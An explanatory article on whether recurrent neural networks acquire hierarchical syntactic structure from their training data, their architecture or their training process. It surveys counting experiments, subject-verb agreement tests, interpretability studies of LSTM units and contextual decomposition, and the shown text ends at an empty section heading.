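# Do recurrent networks learn hierarchical structure from data or inherit it from their architecture?

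## What the question means and how it can be tested

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. After each element, it computes a new hidden state (a list of numbers it keeps) from the old one and the element just read, using the same weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) at every step. Linguists describe sentences as phrases nested inside larger phrases. Nothing in the network's design corresponds to a phrase, yet recurrent networks trained on plain text often behave as though they tracked those phrases. This behaviour might come from the text, the network's design, or the way training proceeds, and most of the experiments on its cause date from 2016 to 2021. The question grew out of a much older dispute about how children learn to talk.

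Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks as the central architecture. A transformer's attention mechanism processes all positions of a training sequence at once, while a classical recurrent network must process them in order. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequential processing as the main barrier to scaling. Recurrence is still used in 2026 in state-space models such as Mamba, which keep the update linear so that it can run in parallel, and in hybrids that mix linear recurrent layers with attention. One such hybrid is the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, in which 69 of 93 layers are recurrent, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

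### Phrases inside phrases

Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Its parts, and the parts of those parts, form a tree:

```
the keys to the cabinet are on the table
├── the keys to the cabinet
│   ├── the keys
│   └── to the cabinet
│       ├── to
│       └── the cabinet
└── are on the table
    ├── are
    └── on the table
        ├── on
        └── the table
```

This organisation is the sentence's hierarchical structure. Each group of words in the tree is a constituent, meaning that it acts as one unit. For example, "they" can replace "the keys to the cabinet", but no single word can replace "cabinet are", even though those two words are adjacent. The tree also determines the verb's form. "Are" is plural because the subject phrase is built around "keys", whereas a learner that matched each verb to the nearest noun would produce "the cabinet is".

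A learner's representation of a phrase is compositional if it combines the representations of the parts according to how the parts are arranged. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, give the example "slice of cake", whose meaning follows from "slice", "of" and "cake". The meaning of "piece of cake", in the sense of an easy task, does not follow from its words, so a learner has to store it whole. A network can be sensitive to hierarchy without being compositional. To choose "are" to agree with the subject "keys", it would only need to carry one number marking a plural subject from "keys" to the verb, without representing the phrase in between. Correct agreement is therefore evidence of sensitivity to hierarchy, but only weak evidence of composition.

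### What the networks compute

The oldest of the three designs in these experiments is the simple recurrent network, or SRN, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990. Its whole mechanism is one line:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that represents the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, and the network learns the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ during training. The function tanh squashes every entry into the range between −1 and 1. Information from an early word must survive this mixing and squashing at every later step. The training signal passes back through the same steps and tends to fade on the way (the "vanishing gradient" problem).

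Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. It has a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, set out the update, which in a slightly condensed notation is:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f)$$
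$$i_t = \sigma(W_i [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o)$$
$$v_t = \tanh(W_v [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_v)$$
$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ v_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \circ g(c_t)$$

The square brackets join the current word's vector and the previous hidden state end to end. The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $g$ is either tanh or the identity function. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $v_t$ is added. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which the network uses to make predictions. While the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell keeps its value unchanged for any number of steps.

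The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, dates from 2014 and has two gates and no separate cell. Its last line is

$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \circ h_{t-1} + u_t \circ v_t$$

where the gate $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate $v_t$ again comes out of a tanh. The new state is thus a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, and it can never leave that range. The LSTM's forget and input gates are separate and can both stand at 1, in which case the cell adds where the GRU averages, and its value can grow without limit.

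### Counting

Practitioners long treated the LSTM and the GRU as near equivalents, and for many applied tasks they are. The difference shows up when a network has to count. Suppose the task is to accept strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's, the language that theorists write as $a^n b^n$. Let one entry of an LSTM's cell have its forget and input gates at 1 throughout, and let the candidate be +1 for every a and −1 for every b. On the string aaabbb the cell then runs as follows:

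| Symbol read | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate added | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cell state afterwards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A final count of 0 means the string has as many a's as b's; aaabb would end on 1 and aaabbbb on −1. The network also has to reject any a that follows a b, but it can do that with an ordinary two-way switch. The required gate values lie at the extremes of σ and tanh, so training does not need to find precise weights, only large enough ones. For example, an input of 10 to σ gives 0.99995.

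An LSTM can count in principle, but training may not find the solution. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained one-layer LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden dimensions on $a^n b^n$, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to $n = 256$, and a plot of its cell state showed dimensions that rose through the a's and fell through the b's. The GRU failed within its training range, also accepting strings with one b too many from $n = 39$. On a thousand random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. On $a^n b^n c^n$, which requires two counters, they scored 98.6% and 86.9%.

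Training finds the outline of the counting algorithm but gets the constants slightly wrong. If each a adds 0.99 to the cell and each b subtracts only 0.98, then after a hundred of each the cell holds 1, as if one b were still to come. Weiss and colleagues describe this sort of error, and past $n = 256$ their LSTM made it and accepted strings with an extra b. Later work found the same weakness. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) points to the forget gate, which shrinks the count at every step, whatever the input, if it is a little below 1. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), the best LSTM trained on $n$ up to 21 was correct up to 72, then began to predict the end of the string one symbol early.

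A GRU has to store its counts as values between −1 and 1. It could halve a value at each *a*, but after twenty *a*'s less than a millionth of the original would be left, and the GRU has no matching operation to double it again. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory.

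If an LSTM's input gate is tied to its forget gate, so that $i_t = 1 - f_t$, the cell averages old and new values as the GRU does. By the analysis of Weiss and colleagues, a single cell entry can then no longer count without bound. Danieli and colleagues used tied gates in the LSTM variant that they scaled to seven billion parameters in 2025, and the model predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. Unbounded counting therefore seems to help little in predicting ordinary text.

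Tracking nested phrases takes more than counting. A counter is enough to check that brackets of one kind are balanced, but with two kinds it would miss the error in ([)], which has the right number of each bracket but crosses the pairs. To reject that string, a network must keep track of which bracket opened most recently, which requires something like a stack, a memory that returns the last item stored first. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained LSTM, GRU and SRN networks on bracket strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. With one kind of bracket, median accuracy was 100% for the LSTM, 84% for the GRU and 7% for the SRN. With two kinds, the LSTM fell to 0.2%, and it reached only 31% on new strings no longer than those in training. These networks had four hidden units, so the failure is weak evidence about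 what a larger LSTM could learn, but it does show that a network can learn to count without learning to track nesting. Researchers still use this distinction. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) includes $a^n b^n c^n$, balanced brackets and stack operations in a set of sixteen small tasks for comparing modern sequence layers.

The ability to count might even hinder an LSTM. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) observe in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* that counting the words of a sentence means keeping track of linear position. This could make a rule about word order easier for the LSTM to learn than a rule about phrases.

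### Inductive bias and the argument about children

The last point is about what a network tends to learn, not what it can compute. Suppose someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a *blick*. One learner concludes that "blick" means triangle, another that it means blue object, and the example supports both. McCoy and colleagues use this case to introduce inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the training data. Every learner has an inductive bias, since any finite set of examples fits more than one generalisation.

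Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, made in works of 1965 and 1980, holds that humans have an innate bias towards rules based on hierarchy. Children hear questions such as "Does the zebra chuckle?", which fit both a hierarchical rule, stated over the sentence's tree (front the auxiliary verb of the main clause), and a linear rule, stated over word order (front the first auxiliary). Chomsky's premises are that children hardly ever hear sentences that would distinguish the two rules, and that all learners of English nonetheless end up with the hierarchical one. He concluded that the preference for hierarchy must come from the child, since the input does not settle which rule is right.

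Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed the first premise in 2002, but most of the debate has been about whether the conclusion follows. McCoy and colleagues list several rival explanations of the children's preference, including a general bias towards simple grammars, knowledge of what sentences mean, and statistical patterns in the words themselves. A bias towards simplicity is still a bias of the learner, but it is not specific to syntax. If word statistics indirectly favour the hierarchical rule, the input is less ambiguous than the argument requires.

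In the 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*, Elman and colleagues accepted that humans have innate biases and asked where these could reside. They thought the genome was unlikely to specify constraints in symbolic terms such as "clause" and "auxiliary". Innate biases would have to lie in the architecture of the brain, in constraints on how neurons connect, and a preference about syntax would emerge from wiring that isn't specific to syntax. Researchers can test this claim on artificial networks, because a forget gate, like a neuron, isn't specific to clauses. If swapping one gating scheme for another shifts a network from the linear rule to the hierarchical one, then low-level wiring can at least produce a preference about syntax.

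Such a result would provide more limited evidence about children. If a network with no syntactic bias in its design acquired the hierarchical rule from a child's actual input, that would show that Chomsky's conclusion does not follow from the premises for every learner. Failure would show only that this particular network was not enough.

### Data, architecture and training process

Hierarchical behaviour in a trained network has three possible sources. The first is the data, since ordinary text might contain enough sentences like the one about the keys to make the linear rule less accurate than the hierarchical one. The second is the architecture, which includes the gates, the bounds on the hidden state and any built-in tree or stack. The third is the training process, which includes the objective (such as predicting the next word or turning statements into questions), the optimiser that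 adjusts the weights, their initial values, and the length of training.

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) summarise the work that followed McCoy and colleagues' experiments. They report that common architectures, including transformers as well as recurrent networks, learned the hierarchical rule only under special conditions: when researchers supplied the correct parse trees, when the network had first trained on a very large corpus or learned from representations of meaning, or when training continued long after performance on held-out examples had stopped improving. The first condition shows that data and architecture are not perfectly separate influences, because a parse tree adds information about each sentence and, in a tree-shaped network, also determines the wiring.

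DuSell and Cotterell point out that when the training data are fixed and fit both rules, a preference for one rule always reflects a property of the learner. A learning algorithm could even be designed to ignore every hint in its data. A preference for the simpler rule also depends on the learner, because what counts as simple depends on how the learner represents its hypotheses. Since a preference for the hierarchical rule can only come from the learner in this setting, it is more useful to ask how specific the learner's property has to be. Giving a network the correct tree for each sentence supplies most of the answer. Building in a stack, as DuSell and Cotterell propose, requires much weaker assumptions, and limiting the hidden state or training for some extra hours requires almost no assumptions about language.

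The point holds only when the training data are ambiguous. Natural text may not be, so a network that handles agreement well after training on millions of sentences may do so because the data contained enough evidence. Results from natural corpora and small artificial training sets can therefore seem to conflict when they do not.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test varies the architecture. The experimenter trains different networks on the same ambiguous examples, then scores them on a generalisation set, which contains a kind of example that was withheld from training and on which the two rules give different answers. Any difference in scores must then come from the networks, but it may be hard to say which part of them is responsible, because an LSTM and a GRU differ in both the number of their gates and the bound on their states. McCoy and colleagues isolated the effect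 of the bound by building an LSTM with a squashed cell and a GRU without the squashing. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares architectures at a much larger scale. It examines the word-by-word predictions of a transformer and a hybrid, each with seven billion parameters, trained with closely matched data and recipes. The hybrid did better overall, but its advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. This comparison tests what each design predicts well and does not show which of two rules either would learn.

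Researchers can instead keep the network fixed and vary the data, by adding sentences that distinguish the rules or by altering the language's grammar. If the network's behaviour changes, the data caused the change. But it is hard to change only one property of a text. A new word order, for example, also changes the distance between subjects and verbs, and therefore the number of steps over which the network must carry information.

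A third approach keeps the architecture and data fixed and varies the starting weights. The simplest way is to train again with a new seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. In one architecture that McCoy and colleagues tested, an SRN with attention, the share of generalisation examples on which the network followed the hierarchical rule ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across runs that differed only in their seed. A single trained network is therefore poor evidence about its architecture, and an architecture's bias is best understood as a distribution over many runs. Researchers can also choose the starting weights deliberately through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks to find weights from which it learns new tasks quickly. This changes the network's bias through its starting weights alone and leaves the architecture unchanged.

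Finally, researchers can track the order in which a network learns patterns during training. The order alone proves little, because short patterns such as "the" followed by a noun are more frequent and more regular than long ones such as "either … or". A network would probably learn the short patterns sooner even if the long ones did not build on them. To test whether long patterns build on short ones, Saphra and Lopez varied whether an LSTM already knew the sequence of symbols between the two ends of a long dependency, then measured how quickly it learned the dependency.

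## Subject–verb agreement in LSTMs trained on ordinary text

All of these methods assume that there is some hierarchical behaviour to explain. Most of the early evidence for such behaviour comes from tests of whether LSTMs make verbs agree with their subjects.

### The agreement test

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and cut each one off just before the verb. They trained an LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. Given "the keys to the cabinet", the correct answer is plural. Linguists don't need to annotate the sentences, because the original verb gives the answer. The network was small, with 50 hidden units, and trained on only 9% of the sentences. Nearly all the rest were used for testing, so that the test set would include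 enough difficult sentences, which are rare.

The LSTM got 0.83% of the test sentences wrong, but most test sentences are easy because the subject is close to its verb and no other noun intervenes. Even a second network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, had an error rate of just 4.2%. Sentences with attractors, which are nouns between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's, are a better test. When the last noun before the verb is an attractor, a learner that agrees with the nearest noun is always wrong. The LSTM's error rate on such sentences was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. It rose with each additional attractor ("The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two), reaching 17.6% with four. The nouns-only network was wrong up to 84% of the time with four attractors, so the full network must have made good use of the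 words between the nouns.

The network depended heavily on some function words, apparently using them to detect where a clause began. With a single attractor and no relative clause, the error rate was 3.2%. It rose to 9.9% when a relative clause intervened and began with a word such as "that", and to 25% when the clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

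So far the network had trained on the very question that the test asked. Linzen and colleagues compared this with three other training objectives:

| Training objective | What the network receives | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb, with the answer "singular" or "plural" | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The same, plus the singular form of the verb | 0.8% |
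| Grammaticality | Whole sentences, half with the verb's number flipped, labelled right or wrong | 2.5% |
| Next-word prediction | Plain text | 6.78% |

The last objective is ordinary language modelling. Here the model is correct if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". It did worse than the nouns-only network overall, and worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Size did not seem to be the problem, because a Google LSTM with 1.04 billion parameters, trained on a billion words, still made errors on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, against 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that the network needs more direct supervision than next-word prediction to learn agreement. If so, plain text would not be enough to produce hierarchical behaviour, at least in LSTMs.

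### Nonsense sentences and other languages

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues overturned that conclusion about two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). After a careful search for good training settings, they trained LSTMs to predict the next word, using 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. On the 2016 test sentences, their English model far outperformed the earlier language models and came close to the LSTM trained with direct supervision. They did not establish which change in the training caused the improvement.

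They also closed a loophole. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might choose the plural because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and the same inflection. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". At least three words separated the two words that had to agree, and the tests covered several kinds of agreement besides that of subject and verb. For comparison, they tested an LSTM that could see only five words at a time and a model based on the frequencies of five-word sequences. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

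| Language | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense | Five-word frequencies, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

Native Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, and the LSTM was within three points of them on both. Meaning helps the network, but the network can predict agreement without it. Memorised word sequences cannot explain the results either, since the frequency model did little better than guessing.

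In Russian, the five-word LSTM came within about three points of the full network, which suggests that many of the test sentences contain a nearer clue to the right number than the distant noun. Gulordava and colleagues describe such clues in Italian, where an adjective in the intervening phrase often has the same number ending as the noun. English has fewer of these clues, and there the full network led by 16 points. But the English test was also the smallest, with only 41 original sentences.

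Basque is even harder because its verbs agree with up to three arguments, roughly the subject, object and indirect object, and its word order is fairly free. The suffix *-ak* can also mark either a singular transitive subject or a plural object. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM directly to predict the number of each argument from the whole sentence. It was right 87.1% of the time for transitive subjects and 93.8% for the absolutive, the case that objects share with intransitive subjects. English networks had scored over 99% on a similarly unselected sample.

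Part of this gap has nothing to do with hierarchy. Basque speakers often leave the subject out, and 55% of the sentences whose verb marked a plural transitive subject had no noun with the matching suffix. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reversed the task by deleting the case suffixes from the nouns and training the network to restore them, using the verbs as evidence. In sentences containing the verb *da* ("is"), the network's F1 score for *-ak* was 84.1 when the nearest verb was the noun's own and 76.9 when it was not. (F1 combines the share of predicted suffixes that are right with the share of true suffixes found.) One would expect this difference if the network used the nearest verb as a proxy for the right one, though Ravfogel and colleagues considered their evidence for such shortcuts tentative.

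### Two units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined how the English network of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units, handles agreement. They set one unit at a time to zero and repeated the agreement tests. Two units in the second layer stood out, one that mattered only for plural subjects and one that mattered only for singular subjects. Without the plural unit, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without the singular unit, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

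Both units use the LSTM's gates to hold a value unchanged over many steps. At the subject, the forget gate clears the old value and the input gate lets the new one in. While the network reads "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate closes, so "cars" does not overwrite the stored number. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored number influences the prediction.

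To find what sets these gates at the right moments, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicted how many phrases were still open at each word. One of these, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and dropped off immediately afterwards. The strongest connections into the number units came from unit 1150, and they pushed those units' forget gates towards 1 and input gates towards 0. This protects the stored number while unit 1150 is active, and when its activity drops, the number units can take in a new number.

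The network also had ten short-range units, which tracked whether the latest noun was singular or plural. The two long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the network predicted the wrong verb form, so interference from the short-range units may cause some of the errors. Lakretz and colleagues obtained the same main findings in networks trained from other seeds.

This circuit is sensitive to hierarchy, because unit 1150 responds differently to the verb of a relative clause than to the main verb. But the circuit can work without the network combining "near" and "the cars" into a phrase, so it is not evidence of compositional representations.

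### Tracing predictions back to words

Two studies from 2020 examined the same network by measuring how much each word, or each route through the gates, contributed to a prediction. Hao's *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which it illustrates with someone who earns $300 from one job and $100 from another, and keeps $320 after tax. Although the tax applies to the total, it is natural to credit three quarters of the $320, or $240, to the first job. Relevance propagation makes the same proportional split at every step, working backwards from the output to the words. Hao started from the difference between the network's scores for the two verb forms, so each word received a share of that difference.

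Across ten sentence patterns, the network tended to be more accurate on those where the subject more often received the largest share (a correlation of 0.65). Hao concluded that the network matches verbs with their subjects rather than relying on accidental statistics. Ten patterns is a small sample, however, and some of Hao's other results fit this conclusion less well. In sentences like "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs", the subject received the largest share only 32% of the time. Accuracy on this pattern was 84% when the sentence began with a capital letter and 65% when it did not. Hao suggests that capitalized "The" is a cue that the next noun is the subject, because it occurs almost only at the start of a sentence. The network could use this positional cue without building a tree.

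The network did worst when an object relative clause separated subject and verb, as in "The officers that the parents hate laugh". It chose the right verb form in 69% of these sentences and in 57% when "that" was omitted; guessing would give 50%. Even when it was right, "parents" received a larger share than "officers". Hao concluded that the network cannot handle this construction. It scored 81% on sentences such as "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", where the verb is far from its subject but no clause with its own subject separates them. Depth of nesting therefore seems to be harder for the network than distance. The object relative clause is a simple case of centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. Later experiments use artificial sentences with more deeply nested clauses.

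In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) traced the paths by which a subject's number influences the verb the network predicts. They measured how the preference for the correct verb changes as the subject's vector moves from midway between its singular and plural forms to its actual value. By the chain rule, this influence is the sum of the contributions of every path from the subject through the gates to the output. A sentence such as "The boy near the car greets the guy" has 6,946 such paths. The strongest path carried 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. It enters the second layer's cell at the subject and stays there until the verb. Within that cell, the most influential units were the two that Lakretz and colleagues had found.

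Attractors exerted an opposite influence along an equivalent path of their own, without weakening the subject's path, and the network made an error when their influence was larger. Lu and colleagues tested the paths by fixing parts of the network at their average values. Without the attractor's path, accuracy on these sentences rose from 87% to 93%, and without the subject's path it fell to 51%. With the subject's path alone, it was 70%. The subject's path is therefore necessary, but the rest of the network also contributes a good deal, since 70% is only about halfway between guessing and full performance.

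The two accounts differ on sentences where the verb directly follows its subject. Lu and colleagues found that the same two units were still the most influential in these sentences, whereas Lakretz and colleagues could remove either one without harming agreement. Both results can be true if other units also store the subject's number.

### Recurrence and attention

If an LSTM can do this, is it because it is recurrent? Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, argued that it is. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the 2016 agreement data, choosing the best settings for each from the same range. The LSTMs were more accurate both with direct supervision and with next-word prediction, and their lead grew with distance and with the number of attractors. (The LSTMs also did better with next-word prediction than with direct supervision,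 the reverse of the 2016 result.)

In a second task, the network had to decide which of seven logical relations, such as entailment or contradiction, held between two formulas built from six variables and the operators "and", "or" and "not". The two architectures did about equally well after training on formulas with up to twelve operators, but the LSTM did better when the training formulas had at most six, including on longer formulas that it had never seen. Tran and colleagues suggested that an LSTM is forced to learn the structure of its input because it has to compress everything it has read into a single vector. That would be an architectural source of hierarchical behaviour that is not specific to language.

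Later results for transformers undid much of the argument from agreement. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) reported in *Universal Transformers* that a standard transformer was less accurate than the best published LSTM on sentences with one attractor (94.1% against 97.2%), equally accurate with four, and more accurate with five (88.3% against 84.2%). Their model, a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, reached 90.7% with five. It is recurrent in depth but reads all the words in parallel, so it cannot have benefited from compressing the sentence word by word.

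Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, expected the transformer BERT to fail on agreement, but it scored 96% to 97% with one to four attractors. On agreement across object relative clauses with "that", the smaller version of BERT scored 89%, people 85%, and an LSTM from earlier work 50%. Goldberg noted that the comparison is unfair because BERT trained on more text and could also read the words after the verb. BERT was also less robust than these scores suggest. According to *Does BERT really agree?* (2022), attractors do affect it when the sentences offer no clues from meaning. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a larger transformer that outperformed people on almost all of a set of nested agreement sentences.

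Many of these comparisons use models that differ in scale as well as architecture. The transformer GPT had 110 million parameters and trained on a billion words, as *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019) points out, while the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues had 39 million parameters and trained on 80 million words. With equal training data the difference is small. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), transformers averaged 71.9% and LSTMs 70.4% on a broad set of grammaticality tests after training on the same corpora. When the researchers filtered the corpora so that the models had to generalise to the phenomenon under test, the scores were 68.8% and 66.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Recurrence is therefore not necessary for learning agreement, and it seems to give no large advantage. These later studies tested grammar,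 so they do not bear on the logical inference result.

Architecture can still matter in other ways. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) tested 20 combinations of model type and data size on 34 sets of English sentences. With training texts of one million to 40 million words, the type of model made much more difference than the amount of text, and purely sequential models did worse than the others.

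### What agreement leaves undecided

Gulordava and colleagues tentatively inferred from their results that text contains enough information to trigger some syntactic learning in a system with no explicit bias towards syntax. This claim is well supported, but it does not imply that the text alone is responsible. Wikipedia's sentences with attractors favour the hierarchical rule to some extent, and the LSTM's gates are well suited to retaining the subject's grammatical number until the verb. Linzen and colleagues also trained an SRN, which has no gates, with the same number of hidden units and direct supervision. It made about twice as many errors as the LSTM, so gates help but are not essential.

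What an LSTM learns about agreement also appears to depend on which sentences it sees. *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well on easier ones?* (2020) describes LSTMs trained only on sentences with at least one attractor. They scored between 95% and 98% on new sentences with one to three attractors, but on easy sentences with none, they scored 89% under one training objective and 60% under another. LSTMs trained on a natural sample scored 97% to 98% on the easy sentences. A network that had learned the hierarchical rule should have done well on these too, so the networks trained only on harder sentences must have learned something narrower that worked when attractors were present. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that newer language models learn simple agreement early in training but still struggle in complex structures,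 possibly because they rely on specific patterns instead of a general rule.

Studies of the network's units show that a trained LSTM stores the subject's number and uses it at the verb, but they too leave open whether this circuit arose because it helped predict the text or because LSTMs tend to learn it regardless. Later experiments therefore used ambiguous training data or altered versions of English.

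## How an LSTM builds long dependencies out of shorter phrases during training

Saphra and Lopez argued in 2020 that LSTMs learn bottom-up, first learning short phrases and then building longer patterns from them. If so, hierarchical behaviour would come partly from how training proceeds. Their measurements on English suggest that a trained LSTM combines words roughly according to the syntax tree. They used experiments on an artificial language to study how an LSTM learns to do this during training.

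### Local patterns before distant ones

Evidence that recurrent networks learn local patterns first is older than this hypothesis. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time. During the first three passes through the data, they compared an LSTM's predictions with those of simple networks that could see only the last few characters. The LSTM's predictions were at first most similar to those of the network that saw one character, then to those of the networks that saw two, three and four.

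Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found a similar order over longer stretches of text. They trained a two-layer LSTM language model on 227 million words of Wikipedia, and separate LSTMs to predict a label for the next word, such as its part of speech or its topic (the article it came from). They compared the networks using SVCCA, which scores how strongly the activity of two networks correlates after finding the combinations of units that match best. The language model resembled the part-of-speech network most. Its resemblance to the topic network was weakest and took longest to stabilise, although it rose during training. This result concerns distance in the text rather than nesting, because a topic is not a phrase.

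Transformers also learn local patterns early. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two LSTMs and two transformers on the same 25.6 million pairs of sentences. All four first predicted words by their overall frequency, then by the words next to them, and only later made finer distinctions. The LSTM's predictions for the rare word "lollipop" moved towards the word's overall frequency even though this was worse than guessing at random. An LSTM reads words in order, so its early use of neighbouring words is unsurprising, but a transformer has to learn what position means. Chang and Bergen suggest that this order of learning may result from the task of predicting text.

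A newer paper, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott's *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (2026), reports the opposite order in transformers, which learned the most abstract, global statistics of an artificial grammar first and the more local dependencies later. The models overgeneralised from the start, and further training gradually corrected this. Part of the conflict may come from how "global" is defined, since a word's overall frequency is also a statistic of the whole corpus.

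None of these studies tested whether the network builds long patterns from the shorter, more frequent ones. Short patterns might even make long ones harder to learn. Training adjusts the weights by following a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Frequent, simple patterns can dominate the gradient so strongly that the network hardly learns rarer ones. To test their hypothesis, Saphra and Lopez needed a way to see what each word contributes to an LSTM's state.

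### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, had designed such a method for LSTMs, called contextual decomposition. It splits the hidden state at each step into two vectors:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the contribution of some chosen words alone, and $\gamma_t$ is everything else, including any interaction between the chosen words and the others. The method carries both parts forward through the LSTM's equations. The squashing functions and the multiplication by gates in those equations do not split neatly into these two parts.

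Contextual decomposition divides the output of a squashing function such as tanh between the chosen words and the other words by averaging each group's contribution over both orders in which the groups could be added. If the chosen words supply 1 to a unit and the other words supply 2, the unit computes tanh(3) = 0.995. The chosen words contribute tanh(1) = 0.762 if they are added first, but only tanh(3) − tanh(2) = 0.031 if they are added second. Averaging credits the chosen words with 0.396 and the others with 0.599, which add up to 0.995. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

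Multiplication produces interactions. Suppose an input gate of 0.8 consists of 0.3 from the chosen words and 0.5 from the others, and the candidate value of 0.6 consists of 0.4 and 0.2. The cell receives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which expands into four products:

| | Candidate: chosen words (0.4) | Candidate: other words (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: chosen words (0.3) | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gate: other words (0.5) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

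Only the 0.12 comes from the chosen words alone, so it goes into $\beta$ and the remaining 0.36 goes into $\gamma$. At the end, feeding $\beta$ by itself into the network's output layer shows what the network would predict from the chosen words without the rest.

Murdoch and colleagues tried contextual decomposition on an LSTM that classified restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative. The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, and the four older methods they compared it with rated "favorite" in that phrase as negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, so it could separate the effects of a phrase's parts from their combined effect.

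The division of the output into two parts is still approximate. In Saphra and Lopez's experiments, the parts added up to the network's true output with an average error below one part in 100,000. But Saphra and Lopez point out that an accurate sum does not guarantee a correct division. For example, replacing the other words might change $\beta$, even though $\beta$ should depend mainly on the chosen ones.

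### Interaction between words in English

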